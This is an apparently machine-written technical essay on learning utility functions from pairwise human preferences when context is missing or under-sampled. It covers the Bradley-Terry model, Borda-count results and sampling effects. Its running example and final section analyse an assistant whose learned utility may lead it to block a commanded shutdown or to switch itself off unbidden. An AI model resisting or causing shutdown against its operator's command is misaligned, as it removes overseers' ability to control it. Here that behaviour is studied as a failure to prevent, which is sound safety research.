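# Learning utility functions from human preferences when the context is missing or under-sampled

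## Preference data, utility and context

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Each record in a dataset shows which of two options a person picked. A program uses many such records, called preference data, to estimate a utility function, which gives every option a score. Another system can then search for the highest-scoring options. Developers of large language models use this method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the learned utility function a reward model.

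Comparisons are popular because people find them easy. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that an evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical record in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked several language models whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the user preferred the second answer. Developers fit the reward model to the question, the two answers and the winner in each record. They then adjust the language model until its answers score higher, so a mistake in the utility function can become a mistake in the language model's behaviour.

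### From choices to a utility function

People do not choose consistently, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility $u$ and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

If A and B have equal utility, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's utility is one unit higher and to 95% when it is three units higher. The log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) equal A's utility minus B's.

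*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out a simple model of choice that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each time a person compares two options, she adds a random error to the true utility of each and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. The model assumes that the errors have the same spread in every comparison.

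Fitting means finding the utilities under which the recorded choices were most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. Take an invented case with two options and 100 comparisons, in 80 of which people chose A. Write $d$ for $u(A) - u(B)$ and $\sigma(d)$ for the probability that the formula gives to A. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$80 \ln \sigma(d) + 20 \ln (1 - \sigma(d)).$$

Its slope in $d$ is $80 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$. The learned difference is therefore $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Eight choices out of ten or 8,000 out of 10,000 would give the same difference; a larger sample only makes the estimate more certain.

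Almost every answer from a language model is unique, so the program cannot keep a separate number for each option and instead computes the utility from features of the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues show that if the utility is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

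A single scale of utility also makes the model predict choices that nobody has observed. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the two utility gaps add up to 2.77, so the model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when they don't, the fit settles on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with most weight on the pairs that occur most often in the data. The resulting error can remain even when the dataset is large and the fit is well behaved. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices obeyed the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

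### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. In the example above, A and B could have utilities of 1.39 and 0, or of 101.39 and 100. Comparisons therefore don't determine the origin of the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, shows the version of this that matters for language models. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, one can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any preference probability.

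Rawat considers an operator who either keeps or replaces an engine. Keeping it has a reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, while replacing it has a reward of −0.5 at both. Rawat then recovers the rewards with the formula behind direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The recovered rewards are 0.24 for keeping and −1.26 for replacing at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct within each state (1.5 and 0.7), but keeping the engine now scores lower at low mileage than at high mileage, which reverses the true order. The normalisation causes this reversal, so such scores are not comparable across states.

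The unit of the scale is a convention too. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the spread of the random errors in advance and measures utility relative to it. If tired annotators made errors twice as large, the same liking for A would show up as a difference of 0.69 instead of 1.39, and A would win 67% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the utility is determined up to an added constant because the model holds the spread of the errors fixed. If that spread also has to be estimated, comparisons alone cannot determine both.

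If all 100 people choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as $d$ grows, so no finite difference fits best. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that an unconstrained fit could push the difference towards infinity. Developers can keep it finite by penalising large utilities or relying on the smoothness of the network. The size of the learned difference then depends partly on that constraint and not only on what people want. Such unanimity is likely to arise in choices about whether a system should obey a clear instruction.

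Some options may never be compared with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. The fitted function will still output a score for each, but nothing in the data supports comparing the two scores. Scores for a fixed list of options are comparable exactly when the comparisons connect the options, meaning that however the list is divided into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one from the other.

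Pukdee and colleagues looked for the effect of poor connections in real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset ranked 74% correctly, and the researchers attributed its lower accuracy to the dataset's emphasis on safety-related comparisons. Four datasets are a small sample, and the model trained on the least connected one did no worse than the HH-RLHF model, so the measure of connection is a rough guide at best.

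### Context, recorded and unrecorded

A context variable is a fact about the situation, rather than about the options, that changes which option a person prefers. If the diners in a canteen want soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, temperature is a context variable. It can be missing from the data in several ways.

- **Never recorded.** The canteen keeps only a tally of soups and salads. Nobody can tell afterwards which marks in the tally come from cold days.
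- **Recorded but not given to the model.** The till prints a date on every receipt, so anyone could look up the weather, but the analyst fits one utility for soup and one for salad and leaves the date out. The result is the same as with the tally.
- **Recorded but rare.** The analyst does include the temperature, but the canteen opens only from May to September and has had three cold days. The estimate for cold days rests on those three.

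*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the learned utility function. Context is hidden both when the canteen keeps no dates and when the analyst ignores them. If the data include only three cold days, cold weather is an under-sampled context. An analyst who ignored the dates only has to refit the function with them, while a record with too few cold days needs more data from such days. A temperature that was never recorded may be impossible to recover.

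Researchers may deliberately leave recorded information out of a utility function. The method of Kaufmann and colleagues uses response times as a sign of how strongly people prefer one option. It uses records such as the annotator's identity to group comparisons whose response times can be meaningfully compared, then fits a utility function that takes only the items as input. This suits the method's purpose, but the utility function cannot represent any effect of the annotator's identity on the choices themselves.

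Siththaranjan and colleagues describe hidden context with a utility $u(\text{option}, z)$, where $z$ is the hidden fact. The dataset shows only the choice probabilities averaged over $z$. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and always prefer other content, while the remaining 20% always prefer to read about the grant. The other content is then preferred in 80% of comparisons, and the fitted utility difference is 1.39.

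That is the same number as in the example with A and B, where it could describe one person with a mild preference who sometimes wavers. It doesn't describe any of the students, because each has a firm preference and a fifth of them have the opposite preference from the rest. A utility function fitted to such merged comparisons is a pooled utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the compared pairs are a uniform random sample, a pooled utility ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others.

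### Where hidden context comes from

The most common piece of missing context is the annotator's identity. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives each annotator her own utility function, while the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Rawat concludes that pooled comparisons yield a compromise that depends on who labelled the data and on the formula used to fit the model, rather than a neutral "human preference".

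Labelling instructions are another source of missing context. Anthropic's raters judged which answer was more helpful in one part of HH-RLHF and which was less harmful in the other. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock may lose on helpfulness but win on harmlessness, and a model trained on the merged data does not receive the instruction as input. Annotators may also react to other facts missing from the model's input, such as the day of the week or the month.

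Siththaranjan and colleagues also count momentary error as hidden context, which stretches the term somewhat. Choice models have a noise term for independent errors with the same spread for every option, and with enough comparisons such errors leave the order of the options intact. But real inconsistency is often of another kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. She may have a weak preference, in which case training on it is defensible. She may also have no opinion, or she may be reacting to the wording or the order of the options.

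Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish such explanations. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the utility difference multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default that does not depend on utility. With full attention, the 1.39 from the earlier example could come from a utility difference of 1.39 and no default, no utility difference and a default of 1.39, or a utility difference of 1 in favour of B and a default of 2.39 towards A. All three predict 80%, so collecting more comparisons in the same passive way cannot distinguish them.

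Hidden context can also be spread unevenly over the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) observes that users' objectives influence both the questions they ask and the feedback they give. The canteen has the same problem if it cooks its best soups in winter. The weather then changes both the diners' tastes and the menu, and the tally counts both effects as a preference for soup.

### The running example: a system that someone can switch off

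In most of these cases the hidden fact shifts a preference for some people or on some days, but a command to shut down reverses it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that learns a human's utility from her choices between acts. Each act is written $[a, x]$, where $x$ is the way the assistant does its task and $a$ is the shutdown variable, equal to 1 if the system ends up off and 0 if it ends up on. For a customer-service assistant handling a complaint about a defective product, $x$ might be to refund the customer at once, to refuse, or to ask for the product back.

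The human also gives a shutdown command, $a^*$, with $a^* = 1$ if she wants the system off and $a^* = 0$ if she wants it on. Benavoli and colleagues express her preference given the command as a task utility $v(x)$, which depends only on how the assistant does the task, plus a shutdown margin $\gamma$, which is added when the act's shutdown variable matches the command.

| Command | System ends up on ($a = 0$) | System ends up off ($a = 1$) |
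|---|---|---|
| Stay on ($a^* = 0$) | $v(x) + \gamma$ | $v(x)$ |
| Shut down ($a^* = 1$) | $v(x)$ | $v(x) + \gamma$ |

The shutdown variable $a$ and the shutdown command $a^*$ take the same values, but the system sets $a$ as part of its act, while the human sets $a^*$ as part of the context. A dataset can therefore describe every act in full and still lack the command. Suppose that on Monday the operator tells the assistant to shut down, and she prefers $[1, x]$ to $[0, x]$. On Tuesday she tells it to stay on, and she prefers $[0, x]$ to $[1, x]$. Her preferences are consistent given the commands, but if the dataset omits the commands, the two records contradict each other and the fitting procedure treats her as inconsistent.

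Rawat's engine illustrates a limit that applies even to complete records. The operator compares acts under one command at a time, so her choices do not determine how she would value being in a situation where she wants the system off relative to one where she wants it on. Evaluating an act that changes the command, such as talking her out of a shutdown, requires that comparison.

An assistant with the wrong utility function can fail by staying on when told to shut down, or by switching off when told to stay on. Whether it does either depends on the utility function fitted to the preference data. What function does a system learn if the data don't record the command, or if they record it but include only a few comparisons made under one of the two commands?

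## What is learned when the context is missing from the data

A dataset without the shutdown commands is one case of hidden context, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a pooled utility looks like in any such case. In a hidden context $z$, a person compares $u(A, z)$ with $u(B, z)$ and picks the option with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. Write $O(A, B, z)$ for her chance of picking A over B, which is therefore 1, 0 or ½. The dataset shows only the average of these chances over all contexts:

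$$p(A, B) = \sum_z P(z)\, O(A, B, z).$$

This pooled choice probability is the share of contexts in which A is better, plus half the share in which A and B are equally good.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also allow for errors. They assume that choices within each context follow a Bradley-Terry model, so the pooled probability of choosing A over B is the average of $\sigma(u(A,z) - u(B,z))$ over contexts $z$. The utility difference fitted to this pooled probability can differ from the average utility difference. Suppose A is 4 units better than B in half of the contexts and equally good in the other half. A then wins 98% of the comparisons where it is better and 50% of the rest, or 74% overall. The fitted difference is about 1.05, while the average difference is 2.

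### The learned ranking is a Borda ranking

To see which utilities come out of the fit, suppose there are $n$ options, unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. Each option gets its own freely adjustable utility $\hat u$, and a small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the utilities finite. At the best fit the slope of the loss is zero for every option, which gives

$$\lambda \hat u(A) + \sum_{C \neq A} \big[\sigma(\hat u(A) - \hat u(C)) - p(A, C)\big] = 0.$$

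Without the penalty, this condition means the fitted model predicts each option's total wins correctly. It can still be wrong about every pair, as long as the errors cancel in the totals.

The Borda count of A is its average win rate, $BC(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_C p(A, C)$, where A's comparison with itself counts as ½. Adding that ½ to both sides turns the condition into

$$n \cdot BC(A) = f(\hat u(A)), \qquad f(t) = \lambda t + \sum_C \sigma(t - \hat u(C)).$$

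The function $f$ is the same for every option and always increases with $t$, so one option has a higher learned utility than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. This is Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof and traces the matching of wins back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that choices follow a single Bradley-Terry model. The theorem holds without that assumption, so it also covers a dataset that mixes contexts.

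Pooling preserves the order of any pair that all contexts rank the same way. If A is better than B in every context, A beats any third option at least as often as B does and also beats B, so its Borda count is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this result. In the shutdown example, the command does not affect whether a refund is better than a refusal, provided the system ends up in the same state either way. So a pooled utility can rank refunds and refusals correctly and still be wrong about shutdown.

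Even this guarantee requires that each option's utility can be set separately. A reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear function of fixed features can then rank two options in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. Because the same weights are fit to all comparisons, fitting may misrank a unanimous pair to do better on the others. The proof shows that annotator populations with this problem exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

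### How often people prefer something, and how much

If people could report their utilities as numbers, least-squares regression would choose $\hat u(A)$ to minimise the average of $(\hat u(A) - u(A, z))^2$. This average is smallest when $\hat u(A)$ equals the mean of $u(A, z)$ over contexts, which is the expected utility $\bar u(A)$. Regression on ratings therefore recovers expected utility even if the context is missing, but it needs numerical ratings, which people find hard to give.

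The chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrates the difference. As before, 80% of its users come from high-income families; the utilities here are invented. A high-income student loses 1 unit when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, because the answer is longer than she needs, and a low-income student gains 20. The expected utility of mentioning the grant is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2.$$

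The learned utility difference is still 1.39 against the grant, or −1.39, because the grant wins only 20% of comparisons. The pooled utility favours leaving the grant out, although mentioning it is better on average. Changing the gain to low-income students affects only the expected utility:

| Gain to a low-income student | Expected utility of mentioning the grant | Learned utility difference |
|---|---|---|
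| 1 | −0.6 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 20 | 3.2 | −1.39 |
| 2,000 | 399.2 | −1.39 |

The dataset records that a student preferred the answer with the grant, whether she would gain 2,000 units or 1. It contains the number of people who preferred each answer, but not how much it mattered to them.

Random errors add a little information about the strength of a preference, since people make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is large. If each student follows her own Bradley-Terry model, the high-income students choose the grant 27% of the time and the low-income students almost always do. Overall, the grant wins 42% of comparisons, so the learned difference is −0.34, which still has the wrong sign. A larger gain for the low-income students would not change the sign, because they already choose the grant almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) constructs a population of two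 types in which the standard fit makes the same kind of mistake, and the loss to the population as a whole can be arbitrarily large.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) traces the problem to the S-shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The curve flattens at both ends, so strong preferences count for less than in proportion to their strength. The paper contrasts this with a simple voting model in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to her utility for it. In that model the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of total utility, so with enough voters the best option wins.

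Expected utility is not obviously the right target either. It requires a common scale on which one student's gain of 20 outweighs the losses of four others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's utilities gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the choices. Equal weights are then the natural default.

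Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that bland options can beat distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative, so it has the highest Borda count.

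### When the learned utility does follow the average

People often say that a utility function learned from mixed data "averages over" the contexts. Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives conditions under which the learned function ranks options by their average utility. For each option $A$, the residual $\varepsilon(A) = u(A, z) - \bar u(A)$ is the amount by which the hidden context $z$ moves the option's utility away from its average $\bar u(A)$. The theorem requires the residuals of different options to be independent and have the same distribution. It also requires the difference between two residuals to have a positive probability of falling near zero on each side, which is true for normal and uniform distributions.

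Suppose A has a higher expected utility than B. Their residuals have the same distribution, so the distribution of A's utility is that of B's shifted upwards, and A beats any third option at least as often as B does. A also beats B more than half the time. A's Borda count is therefore higher, and by Theorem 3.1 so is its learned utility. Canteen diners would satisfy the conditions if each had a separate passing mood about each dish and the moods varied equally for all dishes.

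Leaving the shutdown command out of the data violates both requirements. Suppose the shutdown margin $\gamma$ is 10 and the operator gave the command in 10% of the recorded cases. For the same way of doing the task, the expected utility is $v(x) + 9$ for staying on and $v(x) + 1$ for switching off.

| Command | Residual of staying on | Residual of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on (90%) | +1 | −1 |
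| Shut down (10%) | −9 | +9 |

The residual of switching off is the negative of the residual of staying on, so the two are not independent. Their distributions also differ, because staying on has a rare large loss where switching off has a rare large gain. All acts that leave the system on share one residual, so they are not independent of each other either.

A method that recovered expected utility would not solve this problem, because staying on has the higher expected utility by 8 units but is the wrong act whenever the operator tells the system to shut down. Choosing the better answer on average makes sense for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer about the Pell Grant, but an assistant that receives the operator's command can act on it instead of on an average over commands.

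### How a third option changes the order

The grant example might suggest that pooling goes wrong only if most people prefer the option with the lower expected utility. Proposition 3.3 of Siththaranjan and colleagues rules this out. Their proof uses three options and a hidden context that divides the comparisons as follows:

| Share of comparisons | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
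| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected utility** | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but B has the highest Borda count because it beats C so often.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives utilities of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time instead of 60%, and that A beats C 74% of the time instead of 60%. The two predictions for A add up to 120%, the same total as A's actual win rates. Without C, the fit would rank A first.

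This dependence on other options gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters may do in a Borda election. Suppose the contexts in the table are groups of people, and a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B. B then beats C only 70% of the time, its Borda count falls to 0.53, and A comes first. The incentive exists only where the hidden context is a person's identity or goals, not an external condition such as the weather.

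### What no method can recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that no fitting procedure, whether Bradley-Terry or another, can always rank options by expected utility, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind. Their proof describes two worlds, each with options A and B and two equally common contexts. Option A has a utility of 0 in every context in both worlds.

| | B in one context | B in the other | Expected utility of B |
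|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

B wins half of the comparisons in both worlds. The datasets are indistinguishable, so any procedure must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong in at least one world. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) similarly states that when there is more than one annotator and annotators make Bradley-Terry errors, no algorithm can recover the mean utility for every possible population.

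Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst-case damage. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number $\beta$ for how decisively people choose. At $\beta = 5$, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. For this $\beta$, their formulas imply that the best option has at most 6.4 times the average utility of the Borda winner. They also imply that no method can guarantee a factor below about 2.5 if each user supplies one comparison and there are many options. An ordinary population may lose much less than these worst cases.

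Comparisons also leave open why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse datasets that contain anonymous choices between two options and do not allow "no preference" as an answer. An even split is compatible with at least three populations:

- Everyone's choice is random from one moment to the next.
- Half of the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.
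- Nobody has a preference, and everyone guesses because the form demands an answer.

A developer might want to average out the random choices, give the two groups with firm preferences different answers, and ask the undecided people a better question, but the dataset does not show which of these is appropriate. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking each annotator the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between annotators, and that allowing "no preference" as an answer reveals how many people have none. Repeating the question would not detect a hidden context that changes between the first and second time, because the annotator would look inconsistent.

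Other kinds of data contain some of the missing information about strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average utility difference from how long people take to choose. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to identify the different types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about the form of their utilities. These methods concern differences between annotators, so they would recover the operator's command only if something in the extra data varied with it.

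### Borda count as an average of percentiles

Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes the Borda count in another way. Take one context and line up all the options by their utility in it. Replace each utility by its percentile, which is the share of options it beats, with ties counted as half. Write $F_z$ for the function that makes this replacement in context $z$. Then

$$BC(A) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(A, z))\big].$$

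Expected utility averages utilities, while Borda count averages their percentiles. If the utilities in a context are roughly normally distributed, $F_z$ is S-shaped, so Borda count shrinks the differences between very good options and between very bad ones. An option's percentile cannot exceed 100, however much somebody needs that option.

The formula also shows that Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose the chatbot has a hundred possible answers, including one about the Pell Grant and one about essay writing. Both groups put the essay answer at the 50th percentile. High-income students, who are 80% of users, put the grant answer at the 40th, while low-income students put it close to the 100th. The grant answer's Borda count is then about $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 0.52$, against 0.50 for the essay answer, so it ranks higher even though 80% of users prefer the essay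 answer.

The low-income students' preference counts for more here because about 50 answers lie between their two percentiles, while only 10 lie between those of the high-income students. The number of answers in between serves as a rough measure of how strong a preference is, but an odd one, because it depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

### When the pairs are not a uniform sample

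Theorem 3.1 assumes that all pairs are equally likely to appear in the data. Real datasets rarely satisfy this, since developers usually generate the answers with a language model that produces some far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that a modified form of the theorem holds if both members of a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The learned ranking then follows a weighted Borda count, in which a win against a common option counts for more than a win against a rare one.

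Small changes in how often each answer is sampled can reverse the order of the learned utilities. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally common types of people and three answers. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. The first answer wins 49.8% of its comparisons with the second and 57.5% of those with the third, while the second beats the third 52.0% of the time. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, the second has the highest learned utility. At 4%, the first has the highest, because its larger advantage over the third outweighs its narrow loss to the second. Collecting more data in the same way would not restore the correct order.

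They also tested this with a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase. They estimated utilities for three political groups and calculated the Borda counts of the four possible answers. With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight could change the Borda winner. They simulated the comparisons from the survey, so the result shows that the Borda winner can depend on sampling, but not how much it does in an actual preference dataset.

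Near-duplicates have a similar effect. In the example with A, B and C, each additional copy of C adds 0.6 expected wins to A's total and 0.9 to B's. A language model may well produce ten paraphrases of one answer and only one version of another, so the number of copies reflects the model's output rather than anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. The developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

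If the members of a pair are not independent draws, even the weighted Borda count may not describe the result. Frequent pairs weigh most in the fit, as Pukdee and colleagues found, so the same three options and the same win rates (60%, 60% and 90%) give different utilities depending on which pairs a developer collects:

| Pairs in the dataset, in equal numbers | Learned utility of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
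| A–B, A–C and B–C | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

These values are calculated directly from the win rates. When the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, but A has the higher utility. People's preferences are the same in every row.

Gölz and colleagues show how badly such choices can turn out. In their worst case, most comparisons involve one popular answer, and two other answers are rarely compared with each other. The fit matches the comparisons with the popular answer but gets the order of the other two wrong. Developers normally keep the trained language model close to its starting point, so if the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, training in effect chooses between the two misranked ones. The loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$,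 and if the two answers in a pair are correlated, it has no upper limit. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes, may be a practical case because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Some developers build the pairs from separate sources of good and bad answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two such sources, the learned utility of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers has a learned utility of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

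*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies the common case in which the winner is the best of $N$ candidates. If the loser is drawn independently from the same pool, the formula of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the best answer in the pool scores $(N - 1)\ln 2$ more than the median one, which is 2.1 for $N = 4$ and 10.4 for $N = 16$. The order of the answers is the same in both cases, but the developer's choice of $N$ makes the preference look five times as strong.

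Processing the labels can also change the ranking. Developers often collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model fitted to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the example with A, B and C, A beats both others and comes first, whereas fitting to all the votes puts B first. The majority labels happen to agree with expected utility in this example. In the Pell Grant example, they would remove even the record that a fifth of the users disagreed.

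The shares of the hidden contexts also depend on how the developer gathers the data. The 80% in the student-aid example is the share of comparisons made by high-income students, which may differ from their share of applicants if they answer feedback requests more often. The shares can also vary from pair to pair, as in a canteen whose menu changes with the weather. When the shutdown command is missing from the data, the shares are the proportions of comparisons that people made under each command, regardless of how often operators give those commands when the system is in use.

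## How the majority in the data decides whether the system resists or causes shutdown

If a dataset omits the shutdown commands, some of its records favour switching off and others favour staying on, and a single utility function has to be fitted to both. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the more common kind of record determines how the system behaves. They start with the utility function the system should have when the command is available.

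### Three requirements

When the assistant handles a complaint about a defective product, the operator has a plan $[a^*, o]$, which is to handle the complaint in some way $o$ and leave the assistant on or off as she commanded. The assistant can carry out this plan or replace it. An act $[0, x]$ keeps the assistant on, which amounts to blocking if she wanted it off. An act $[1, y]$ switches it off, which amounts to causing shutdown if she wanted it on. The assistant's payoff is the operator's own utility for the act, so it departs from her command only if the learned utility function scores the result higher. Benavoli and colleagues also consider deference, but derive the results below without it.

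They set three requirements:

1. If the operator commands a shutdown, blocking must never be the best act.
2. If she commands the assistant to stay on, causing shutdown must never be the best act.
3. Her preferences about the task must not depend on whether the assistant ends up on or off, and her preference between on and off must not depend on the task.

The first two requirements are strict because they must hold for every choice of $o$, $x$ and $y$. Under a shutdown command, the worst way of handling the complaint with the assistant off must score higher than the best way with the assistant on. The third requirement treats the command as an emergency stop, whose value is the same whatever the machine is doing.

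Not everyone would accept the second requirement. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the corresponding condition from his own version because he does not want to rule out a system that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The requirement is easier to defend for a customer-service assistant, since one that switches itself off whenever a complaint is difficult is of little use, even though it never resists shutdown.

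### Independence makes the utility a sum

Lemma 5 of Benavoli and colleagues turns the third requirement into a formula. It assumes a finite number of ways of doing the task and two ordinary properties of preferences. The first is asymmetry, which means that the operator never prefers A to B and also B to A. The second is negative transitivity: if she prefers A to B, then any third option C is worse than A, better than B, or both. If her preferences also satisfy the third requirement, her utility is a sum of two parts,

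$$u([a, x]) = s(a) + v(x),$$

where $s(a)$ depends only on whether the assistant ends up on or off and $v(x)$ is the task utility. The lemma comes from Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), which has a chapter on when the utility of a whole equals the sum of the utilities of its parts.

An operator's preferences would violate the requirement if she wanted the assistant off after a refusal but on after a refund. No single number for "off" could represent those preferences, because its sign would have to change with the task.

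The lemma also states that the sum is unique up to the choice of unit and origin, but a ranking of finitely many acts usually doesn't determine it that precisely. Suppose the operator wants the assistant on, and her ranking from best to worst is a refund with the assistant on, a refusal with it on, a refund with it off, and a refusal with it off. The sum reproduces this ranking if being on is worth 3 units and a refund is worth 2 more than a refusal, but also if those values are 10 and 1. Her ranking shows only that being on is worth more than the refund, which is enough for the first two requirements.

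### Why the shutdown term has to depend on the command

Proposition 6 states that, given the third requirement, the first two can both hold for every task if and only if the shutdown term $s$ depends on the command. The proof starts by assuming that it doesn't, so that $s(1)$ and $s(0)$ are two fixed numbers. Let $d$ be the largest possible task gain, the difference in task utility between the best and worst ways of handling the complaint.

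Under a shutdown command, being off with the worst handling must beat being on with the best. This requires

$$s(1) - s(0) > d.$$

Under a command to stay on, the same argument with the roles reversed requires

$$s(0) - s(1) > d.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2d$, which is impossible because $d$ cannot be negative.

For any one way of handling the complaint, the first requirement is that "off" ranks above "on", and the second is that "on" ranks above "off". No fixed utility function can satisfy both, whether or not it is a sum. The sum is useful for the other half of the proposition because it shows that only the shutdown term must change with the command, while the task utility can stay the same.

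For that half of the proof, Benavoli and colleagues construct a utility function that meets all three requirements. It is the one that adds the shutdown margin $\gamma$ to every act that obeys the command, and $\gamma$ has to be larger than $d$. Suppose a refusal has a task utility of 0, asking for the product back has 1 and a refund has 2, so that $d = 2$, and let the margin be 3. The four cells then contain these utilities, in the order refusal, return, refund:

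| Command | Assistant ends up on | Assistant ends up off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Shut down | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |

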